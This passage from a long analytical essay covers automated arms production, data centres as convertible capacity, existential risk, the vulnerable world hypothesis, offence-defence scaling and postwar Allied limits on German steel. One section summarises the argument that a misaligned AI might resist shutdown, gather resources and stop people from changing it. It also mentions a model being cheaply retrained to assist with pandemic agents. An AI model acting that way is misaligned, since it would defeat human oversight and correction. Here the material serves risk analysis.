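The faster country now produces eight times as much. The table shows what happens if each country grows smoothly and spends 5 per cent of its output on arms throughout.

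| Years | Output (faster / slower) | Arms made per year (faster / slower) | All arms made since the start (faster / slower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 400 / 200 | 20 / 10 | 22 / 14 |
| 4 | 1,600 / 400 | 80 / 20 | 108 / 43 |
| 6 | 6,400 / 800 | 320 / 40 | 454 / 101 |

By the sixth year, the faster country makes more than three times as many arms a year as its whole economy could have made at the start. The slower country would have to spend 40 per cent of its output on arms to match that, roughly the share that the United States spent on the Second World War at its height. In less than nine years, the 5 per cent of output that the faster country spends on arms would exceed everything the slower one produced.

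The gap in total weapons built is smaller, at about four and a half to one, because the two countries' production rates were closer in the early years. If the slower country had started the race with a hundred nuclear warheads that could survive an attack, it could still destroy its rival's cities in the sixth year. An eightfold lead in production would therefore matter most in a long conventional war, or if the leader used its output to build defences against those warheads.

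Doubling times also determine how large a lead a head start gives. If two countries both double their output every year, one that starts six months earlier stays about 40 per cent ahead. If they both double it every month, the same head start gives a 64-fold lead. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. At the growth rates in the example, a country that began with a quarter of world output would overtake the rest in just over three years.

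The faster country might not keep such an advantage for six years, though, because the slower one could buy robots, copy their designs or steal the software that runs them. Russia and Ukraine similarly both built drones from Chinese parts.

### What automation removes from conversion

American car makers needed up to 23 months to switch to making aircraft engines, partly because they had to retrain workers and wait for new tools. Automation would remove most of the retraining. Once one robot has learned to assemble a fuse, its owner can copy the skill to every robot of the same type through a software update.

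Automation would also remove the need for workers' consent. Factory workers who object to a conversion can strike, resign or tell journalists what they are making. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and the company let the contract lapse. A government with automated factories would need only the agreement of the people who control the software, unless developers had trained the AI systems to refuse certain orders.

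Automation would reduce retooling only where the machines are general-purpose. A humanoid robot can switch from assembling cars to assembling drones, but the die that shaped the car doors is still useless for making drones. Davidson and Hadshar expect humanoids to matter most at first, because today's equipment was designed for human hands. Later, manufacturers would replace them with more specialized and efficient machines. They would then face the same problem as Detroit, where the machines that made civilian production cheapest were the hardest to convert. But an industry that could double within a year could also make new tools quickly.

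### What would still take time

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that shortages of materials would stop the growth. They argue that economies have got round past shortages by mining better, using less or finding substitutes. This argument is good over decades but weaker over a single year, because a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. A two-year shortage can decide a war, and American aircraft makers ran short of aluminium until 1943 even though the world had plenty of ore.

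Energy supply would have to grow almost as fast as output. Solar generation, one of the fastest-growing sources, rose by about 30 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double it every 2.6 years. Even if the world's whole energy supply grew at that rate, it would be less than five times as large after six years. An economy that doubled every year would be 64 times as large by then, so it would have to produce about 13 times as much from each unit of energy.

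Some parts are much harder to make than others. Robots need advanced chips, which a handful of companies make using machines from a single supplier, the Dutch firm ASML. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow-growing type of equipment could hold back everything else if manufacturers found no substitute.

Weapons also need physical tests. In their calculations, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb missed a reaction that more than doubled its yield. Automated factories could build and test many prototypes at once, which would help with problems such as aiming. They could do much less to speed up inherently slow tests, such as checking whether an explosive is still stable after five years in storage.

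### Data centres as convertible capacity

The AI data centre industry is already doubling in less than a year. A data centre is a building full of chips that store data or run software, including AI models. Like a factory, it takes in electricity and turns out products, in this case programs, designs, plans and analysis. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* series that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from an estimated sixfold or so in 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

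In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. How many agents a chip can run depends on how quickly it reads memory and exchanges data, as well as on how quickly it calculates, so newer chips can run more agents than their raw speed suggests. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that two years' production of chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Together, these agents could work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. The supply of fast memory chips limits how many agents can run, and slow construction of data centres could delay their deployment.

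This growth shows how fast people can expand a physical industry when customers will pay enough. It doesn't show that industry can copy itself, because people still build the chips and data centres. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that demand started at 50 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would pass the world's present energy supply in less than nine years.

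A data centre is easier to convert than a factory because its chips can run any software written for them. They can check insurance claims in the morning and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer network in the afternoon. An operator switches between the two by stopping the first job, loading another model if necessary, and supplying new instructions and data. Loading the 810-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 takes about a minute over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second.

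Setting up a useful military system takes longer than that minute. Armed forces keep secret data on isolated networks, so they may have to move the model there or secure part of the data centre. They also have to test whether the model works on their own problems, and officers have to learn when to trust it. But they can do most of this in peacetime with a small number of chips. In a crisis, they could expand to a whole data centre within hours, whereas scaling up a pilot production line for shells would still require a full-sized factory. The conversion is also easy to reverse, so a government loses little by trying it.

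Computing power can help an army design shells, choose targets and steer drones, but factories still have to make the shells and drones. Computing power and manufacturing are also concentrated in different countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China, however, makes more than half of the world's steel, and in 2024 it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. The United States is therefore better placed for an intelligence explosion, while China might be better placed for the industrial explosion that could follow. Davidson and MacAskill raise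 a similar possibility, that authoritarian governments might lose the race to build the most capable AI but still win the race for industrial dominance.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI transforms AI research before it transforms factories, the companies developing it should show signs of acceleration first. The evidence so far is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Its new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment.

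A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

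Both accounts could be right. AI may be contributing a great deal to progress that would otherwise have slowed as the remaining problems got harder. It may also have begun to matter more after the lab collected the data for its October report. But more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement, and Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which would probably have sped things up anyway. The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it rests on measurements, while an executive has reasons to sound optimistic.

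AI can do much of the lab's coding without making its research much faster. The share of the lab's code changes with about 75 per cent AI involvement rose from 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, according to The News International. Yet about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If writing code takes 30 per cent of a research project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 70 per cent as long, so research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. Larger gains would require AI to take over choosing experiments, running them and judging the results.

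Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, set a record on Epoch AI's index of general ability and scored above the earlier trend. This is a possible sign of faster progress, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual evidence, tests of what models can do, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. It proposes measuring the automation and its effects directly, including whether it speeds up AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety work.

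Factories may take much longer to adopt AI than the software industry. Slow adoption is probably not holding AI back in software. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But even the first stage of an industrial explosion requires workers to let an AI system watch and direct them, and regulators to allow it. American manufacturers could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but the largest productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around them. AI could shorten the redesign, but owners would still have to decide to tear out profitable equipment.

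## From more destructive power to existential risk

An economy that doubled its arms output every year would make wars far worse without necessarily threatening human survival. A technology that can be a weapon threatens human survival only if its harm would reach nearly everyone on earth, any survivors could not recover, and somebody would use it on purpose or set it off by accident.

### What extinction would take

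Most weapons harm only what someone aims them at, and nobody could aim them at all eight billion people. Harm reaches the whole world only if it spreads without further effort. A pathogen spreads by copying itself in its victims. Smoke from burning cities or dust from a large asteroid impact could block sunlight and ruin harvests on every continent. Nielsen's 2025 essay gives another example, mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognize them, so the bacteria might spread unchecked and wipe out many species. Researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up.

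Humanity might recover even from a disaster that killed almost everyone. If 99 per cent of people died, more than 80 million would be left, about as many as were alive three thousand years ago. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population regained its earlier size within about two centuries. Survivors of a modern disaster would have better tools and more knowledge, but they would have grown up depending on power grids and long supply chains. Nielsen thinks failed infrastructure and war could kill many of those who survived the initial disaster.

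Few people would knowingly use a weapon that would kill their own families, but a government may build one to frighten its enemies. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system was designed to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were already dead. A false alarm could cause such a system to destroy much of the world without anyone wanting it to.

People who argue about existential risk often blur these distinctions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that both sceptics and believers use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Nielsen deliberately uses one abbreviation for both, because a catastrophe could set off wars and collapses that make it existential. That could happen, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence. Experts still dispute whether even a full nuclear war would cause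 extinction.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits luck rather than careful policy for the fact that people have not drawn one yet, and notes that they cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

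Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had closed every physics department, hundreds of dismissed physicists would have wondered what it was hiding. A ban on glass might have won support after a few cities had been destroyed, but broken panes would have remained available for decades. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon cities, and those caught with banned materials are summarily executed.

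In reality, fissile material is hard to make. Nobody knew that in advance, so Bostrom argues that another discovery might turn out worse. In its exact form, his hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

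- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

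| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few ill-intentioned people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people each have a reason to do a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
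| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, devastating effect | A physics experiment that turns the earth into "strange matter" |

In a Type 1 vulnerability, the more destructive a weapon is, the less easy it has to be to make for civilization to be at risk. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that would kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

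An accident can also have a political cause. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition that ten more years of study could have resolved. They might well have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class the resulting disaster as Type 2a rather than Type 0, because rivalry would have caused it as much as bad luck.

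The hypothesis concerns devastation, which Bostrom defines as an event that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is far below extinction, since killing 15 per cent of people today, about 1.2 billion, would leave nearly seven billion alive. He chose it because he wanted to know what would justify drastic changes in policing and government, and a disaster of that size might be enough. He also defines an existential version of the hypothesis but does not argue for it at length.

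The "easy nukes" scenario is a better argument for ordinary catastrophe than for existential catastrophe. Even in Bostrom's most pessimistic version, the wars end once too little industry is left for anyone to build a bomb, and some people survive. The best argument for calling this outcome existential is that the survivors would remember or rediscover how to make the bombs, and could destroy industrial society each time they rebuilt it. The loss might then be permanent even though the species survived.

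Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false, not that it is true. Technology could pose an existential risk even if the hypothesis is false. A technology with a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity would not meet the hypothesis's standard of "extremely likely", but it would still be more dangerous than anything people had made before.

### The arithmetic of many actors

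The reasoning behind Type 1 is that in a large enough group, somebody will do almost anything. If each of n actors has a chance p of using a weapon in a given year, and each decides independently, then:

chance of at least one use in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table takes p as 0.1 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Number of actors | Chance of use in a year | Chance of a century without use |
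|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | Practically none |

Nine states currently have nuclear weapons. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using them in a given year. For a thousand armed actors to be as safe as those nine, each would have to be about 110 times less likely to use the weapon, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 110,000. The number of actors therefore matters a great deal, even if nearly all of them are responsible.

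The calculation assumes that actors decide independently, but nuclear states don't. Threats of retaliation restrain them, while one attack can provoke another. If nine governments always acted together, with a 0.1 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each year, a century without use would be 90 per cent likely instead of 41 per cent, but any use would involve all nine arsenals. Actors who influence one another may keep the peace for longer but fight a much worse war when it fails, which is the greater danger to human survival. Terrorists also copy one another, and Bostrom expects that a first attack with an easily made weapon would give many other people the idea.

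The chance of use also changes over time. According to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first before the mid-1960s, when missile submarines and other forces that could survive an attack made retaliation fairly certain. Uncertainty about the rate also affects the chance of a century without use. Suppose the combined yearly chance for all nine states is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.7 per cent. The average is still 0.9 per cent, but the chance of a century without use is 54 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if the rate were known to be 0.9 per cent, because the lower rate would make such a century very likely.

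A thousand new actors would also differ from the nine governments. A government has cities to lose, and its leaders usually want to stay in power, but a cult may have neither of these restraints. But if the thousand were mostly universities and drug companies, their average chance of deliberate use could be far below 0.1 per cent, though they might have more accidents.

Finally, the table gives the chance of use, not of extinction. If nine actors together had a 0.9 per cent yearly chance of using nuclear weapons, and one use in a hundred led to extinction, the risk of extinction would be a little under 1 per cent per century. A disease that could spread to everyone from a single release might cause extinction in a much larger share of uses. A modest increase in the number of people who can make such a disease could therefore raise the risk of extinction more than a large increase in the number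 who can make a crude bomb.

### Why AI is said to raise the risk

One reason is that AI could find new dangers faster than institutions respond, as Nielsen fears. As a rough illustration, if researchers discover a serious danger every 20 years and governments take ten years to contain each one, the world faces an uncontained danger about half the time. If discoveries come every two years and containment still takes ten, about five uncontained dangers exist at once. If AI also shortened containment to one year, the world would again face an uncontained danger about half the time.

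Nielsen thinks the best objection to his own worry is the success of institutions. People usually let inventors proceed and fix problems as they appear, and for every case like leaded petrol there are thousands of innovations whose early problems were largely overcome. He answers that this works only if dangers arrive slowly enough, and that even experts can be badly surprised. For example, Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry, but he told President Truman, speaking as "an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

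AI may also increase the number of capable actors. The controlled studies of AI and biology have not settled how large this effect is, but given the arithmetic above, even a small one would be worrying.

The other reason is that AI systems might escape human control. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a powerful system may pursue a goal they didn't intend. Whatever the goal, the system can better achieve it by staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing people from changing it. If the system also became much more intelligent than people, they might be unable to stop it. Each step is open to doubt, and the argument usually assumes AI more general than any that existed when Swoboda and colleagues wrote.

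Nielsen thinks the wider problem is that advanced AI will put enormous power into the world, whoever or whatever ends up using it, and that loss of control is only a special case of this. He thinks focusing on loss of control has done harm in two ways. Some people find rogue AI implausible and so dismiss the whole risk. Others work on *alignment*, which means making AI systems do what their users or developers intend. This makes the systems more useful and so speeds up their development, but it does nothing about users who intend harm.

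One reader of Nielsen's 2025 essay replied that developers could align AI with a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. Nielsen would presumably answer that somebody else will build a system without the principle, or remove it. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that retrained an open model to be much more helpful with pandemic agents, for only a few hundred dollars. The same reader's stronger objection was that AI systems that already ran factories, robots and infrastructure could deprive people of what they need to live without inventing any new weapon. That danger would come from wide deployment, whereas Bostrom's Type 1 concerns harm that a few people can cause cheaply.

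Nielsen is right that power is common to both problems, but calling loss of control a "special case" understates how much it changes the argument. With every other dual-use technology, a person has to supply the hostile purpose or make the mistake that directly causes the harm. A misaligned AI system could supply the harmful purpose itself, even if all its users meant well. Copies of one model would also share its flaws, so a million of them might all behave well for years and then all fail in the same circumstances. Alignment work reduces this danger even if it does nothing to prevent misuse, so the possibility of misuse is a reason to do other work as well, not to stop working on alignment.

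### Is destruction getting easier for small groups?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He said he had never seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft or hacking, though many people in the technology world were then saying they could.

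He quotes two others with similar doubts. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that one person alone can't kill more people today than one person could two thousand years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle scored as high per dollar as nuclear weapons, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

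Kelly's claim is probably too strong, since an airline pilot can now kill everyone aboard. But one of the deadliest recent attacks by a single person used fire, one of the oldest weapons. In 2003, an arsonist with a carton of flammable liquid and a lighter killed 192 people in an attack on a subway train in Daegu, South Korea.

The lack of a trend is good evidence against the claim that small groups are already becoming steadily more destructive. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, because his black ball would be a sudden change. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from records of bomb damage up to 1944. Cost per death is also a poor guide to weapons that copy themselves, because a disease or a computer worm costs no more if it reaches a million victims than if it reaches ten. But people who expect a sudden change that no trend would reveal can't also cite trends as evidence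 for it, so they have to rely on arguments about particular technologies.

Hanson also objects that Bostrom describes what stronger policing and global governance could prevent but says almost nothing about their dangers, because Bostrom considers them well known. Hanson thinks anyone who looks for new benefits of strong government should look equally hard for new drawbacks. He uses the legal maxim "bad cases make bad law" to warn against designing institutions around extreme and unlikely events. He adds that policymakers have handled such scenarios badly before, as with early fears about nanotechnology.

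The objection matters even to someone who cares only about existential risk, because a world government able to watch everyone could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Such a government would reduce existential risk overall only if it lowered the risk from technology by more than the risk of tyranny it added.

### When attackers and defenders both invest more

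If AI gives both sides more of everything, the result depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that in several kinds of conflict, as both sides invest more, the extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

For example, a wall along half of a border is nearly useless, because an invader can go around it. Building the second half adds much more protection than building the first, because it closes the gap.

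Their model of software attacks can be worked through by hand. A program has N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If neither side can find more than N, the attacker can expect to be left with:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
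|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender mostly find different software flaws, so the attacker gains. Later the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker has few left to use. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, as two teams did with PHP, that favours the defender further.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that every flaw the defender finds gets fixed. Suppose both sides find all ten flaws, but users install only half the fixes. The attacker then has five usable flaws, twice as many as at the worst point in the table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that the good result requires companies to invest in defence. Leading technology companies do, but many other organizations may not, and attackers will have AI even if their victims don't.

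*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a less comforting conclusion. Attackers can use some of their AI to undermine the defender's AI, and they gain more from doing so the more the defender relies on AI. A defender can therefore lose an initial advantage as its own investment grows. Both models are highly simplified, and they differ mainly in whether defences stay effective after the defender has invested in them.

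Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee their pattern. Attacks on a fully defended point must fail, and a defender that spends enough must be able to defend every point fully. Until then, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps in the defense. Finally, an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole.

Missile defence probably breaks the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way and each has some chance of missing. If each side fires ten missiles and every interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires a thousand, 200 get through. The share is the same, but 200 nuclear warheads could end a country, whereas two would cause a terrible disaster.

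Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with diseases to later research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Defending every point would require protection against diseases that nobody has designed yet. This is conceivable. Nielsen relates an observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, so rich societies could perhaps make their buildings much safer if they had to. But the model is much more reassuring about software, where attacks rarely kill anyone directly, than about missiles and diseases, which are more likely to kill on a global scale.

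### Can growth pay for safety?

Economic growth creates new dangers, but it also provides money to deal with them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress may therefore make humanity safer in the long run.

They start from the *hazard rate*, the chance of an existential catastrophe in each short period. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, and:

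chance of long-term survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

If the yearly risk of existential catastrophe stays above some fixed positive level forever, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. Halting progress at a dangerous level of technology would therefore only delay the catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the Cold War again.

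If a safer period lies ahead, reaching it quickly helps. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage with a yearly risk of 0.9 per cent. If the stage lasts a century, the chance of surviving it is 41 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 64 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a safer period could lie ahead because safety is a luxury good. As people get richer, another holiday adds less to their lives while staying alive is worth more, so they will give up more consumption for protection. Risk might then rise with early development and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have. Aviation fits this pattern, with Nielsen reporting that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. But airlines have a strong reason to pay for prevention, because a crash hurts their own customers and profits. A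 company that makes extinction slightly more likely spreads the harm over everyone, including people not yet born, and does not have to compensate them.

In their own illustration, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and rising by 2 per cent a year. Jumping ten years ahead then raises the chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent.

The argument also changes if the danger comes from discovery itself, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from living with technology that already exists. If each of ten discoveries has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90 per cent, whether they take ten years or a hundred. The speed of discovery then doesn't affect the total risk, but stopping would reduce it. If making many discoveries at once is more dangerous than making them one after another, going faster is harmful unless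 it leads to enough extra spending on safety.

Policy matters even more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their main model that a planner strikes the best balance between consumption and safety. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result, and give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable regardless of technology. In that example, speeding up technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Nielsen fears something very similar from AI.

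Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, gave a reason to expect such failures in a discussion of an early version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Governments may spend on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are. The Cold War is evidence for this, because the United States and the Soviet Union got richer for four decades while building up a combined arsenal that peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. They made deep cuts when their rivalry eased, rather than when either country reached a certain level of income.

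In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all progress in a world that already has nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one for speeding up a single risky field, because their central result concerns overall progress. They also say it is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by leading them to regulate strictly sooner.

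### A friendly world, and the record since 1945

In his 2023 notes, Nielsen calls the opposite of Bostrom's view the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He believed something like this for most of his life, and thinks many technology enthusiasts still assume it without argument. It made sense when even medium-scale destruction was hard to cause.

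Nobody can test either hypothesis properly, since both are about all future technologies. Even a disaster would not show that disaster had been inevitable. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could perhaps start a fire that took oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows that a world can seem safe because its inhabitants don't yet know enough to destroy it. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a scale, and prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time.

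The best evidence that the risk is low is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. But this is strong evidence only against a yearly risk above about 3.6 per cent, which would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. If the yearly risk had been 0.9 per cent, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been 48 per cent. We can't tell from the record whether the yearly risk is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, although the first would probably lead to nuclear war within a century and the second probably would not for thousands of years.

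Near misses suggest that the risk of nuclear war was not tiny. Nielsen credits two Soviet officers with each preventing a full-scale nuclear war: Vasili Arkhipov, who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Stanislav Petrov, who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Scholars disagree about how close the world came. The same events show that people and procedures sometimes stop a disaster, but a system that relies on one officer's judgement has little margin for error.

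Humanity's survival so far is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. If a nuclear war had killed a billion people, historians would still be around to record it, so the absence of such a war from the record is some evidence about how likely it was. But nobody would be left to record an extinction, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was.

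A related argument is that if a simple process could destroy the world, it would already have happened by chance. People have used this argument to dismiss ice-nine, the fictional form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. Nielsen replies that water molecules can form so many arrangements that billions of years of random motion have produced almost none of them. Scientists use what they know to find the arrangements that matter instead of searching at random, which is how they built a bomb that had never formed by chance in nature.

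## Which dual-use technologies can be controlled

After the Second World War, the Allies tried to stop Germany from rearming by limiting how much steel it could make. Heavy weapons need steel, but so do railways, bridges and tractors, and within eighteen months Britain and the United States had given up the original limit. Later attempts to control dual-use technologies have tended to work better when governments could tell weapons from civilian goods and could admit inspectors without giving away other secrets.

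### The limits on German steel

In March 1946 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed that occupied Germany could keep enough steelworks to make 7.5 million tons of steel a year, but could produce no more than 5.8 million tons in any one year. TIME magazine described the production limit as a compromise between a Soviet proposal of 3 million tons and a British one of 12 million, and put it at about a quarter of prewar output. The Allies also banned fourteen industries and limited twelve others to between 11 and 80 per cent of their prewar output.

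The Allies wanted to remove Germany's capacity for war, but they also wanted its machinery as reparations. According to a U.S. State Department telegram, the American general Lucius Clay stressed that the plan for German industry was meant to let the Allies take machinery early, rather than to limit production. But he counted the long-term limit on steelworks among the plan's disarmament aims.

Synthetic ammonia was hard to control because it is used to make both fertilizer and explosives. The Allies put it on their list of banned German industries, but Germany needed the fertilizer, so they let the plants run until the country could pay for imports.

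In August 1947 Britain and the United States, which by then ran their two zones of Germany as one economy, allowed those zones alone to make 10.7 million tons of steel a year. *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (German History in Documents and Images, 1947) gives their reasons. The zones held at least 6 million more people than in 1936 and could not feed them. They needed at least $2 billion of imports a year, at least half of it food, seed and fertilizer. To pay for these imports, they would have to export about 15 per cent more than in 1936, when their exports were worth about $1.75 billion at 1947 prices. Metals, machinery and chemicals had earned two-thirds of the export income. If the Allies kept those industries small, all the others would have to raise their exports by about 90 per cent, which the planners called "obviously impracticable".

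The planners also concluded that 5.8 million tons would not have supported even the smaller economy that the Allies had planned in 1946. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that a higher limit would not break the agreement with the other occupying powers, because Britain had accepted the 1946 plan only on condition that Germany became a single economy again, which had not happened (Hansard, 1947). The new ceiling was well above what the zones could make at the time. Experts cited in TIME's *The Road Back* thought the zones would need until 1951 to reach it, even with good luck.

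The original limit of 5.8 million tons would not have been much of a safeguard anyway. That is enough steel for more than 190,000 tanks of 30 tonnes each, over twice as many as American factories built in the whole war. A limit low enough to prevent rearmament would have left almost no steel for civilian use.

Explosives plants were much easier to deal with. Under the 1947 plan, the Allies would remove or destroy between 40 and 50 per cent of the two zones' chemical capacity and still leave a chemical industry of about its 1936 size. This was possible because more than three-quarters of the capacity they were removing was in explosives plants built for the war, which nobody needed in peacetime.

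### From the Ruhr Authority to the Coal and Steel Community

The Ruhr, in western Germany, was Europe's most industrialized region, and French steelmakers depended on its coal. In November 1948 the British and American authorities decided, without consulting France, that a future German government could settle who owned the region's mines and steelworks. The French protested. CVCE's *The Ruhr question*, a collection of documents from a research centre on European integration, traces the dispute through diplomatic notes and newspaper cartoons of the time.

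In April 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up an International Authority for the Ruhr. According to the preamble in CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), the Authority was meant to keep the region's resources from being used for aggression and to give other countries fair access to its coal, coke and steel. It divided these products between German buyers and export, and was also supposed to prevent transport charges and prices that discriminated against foreign customers. Many Germans resented the Authority because it controlled only German industry.

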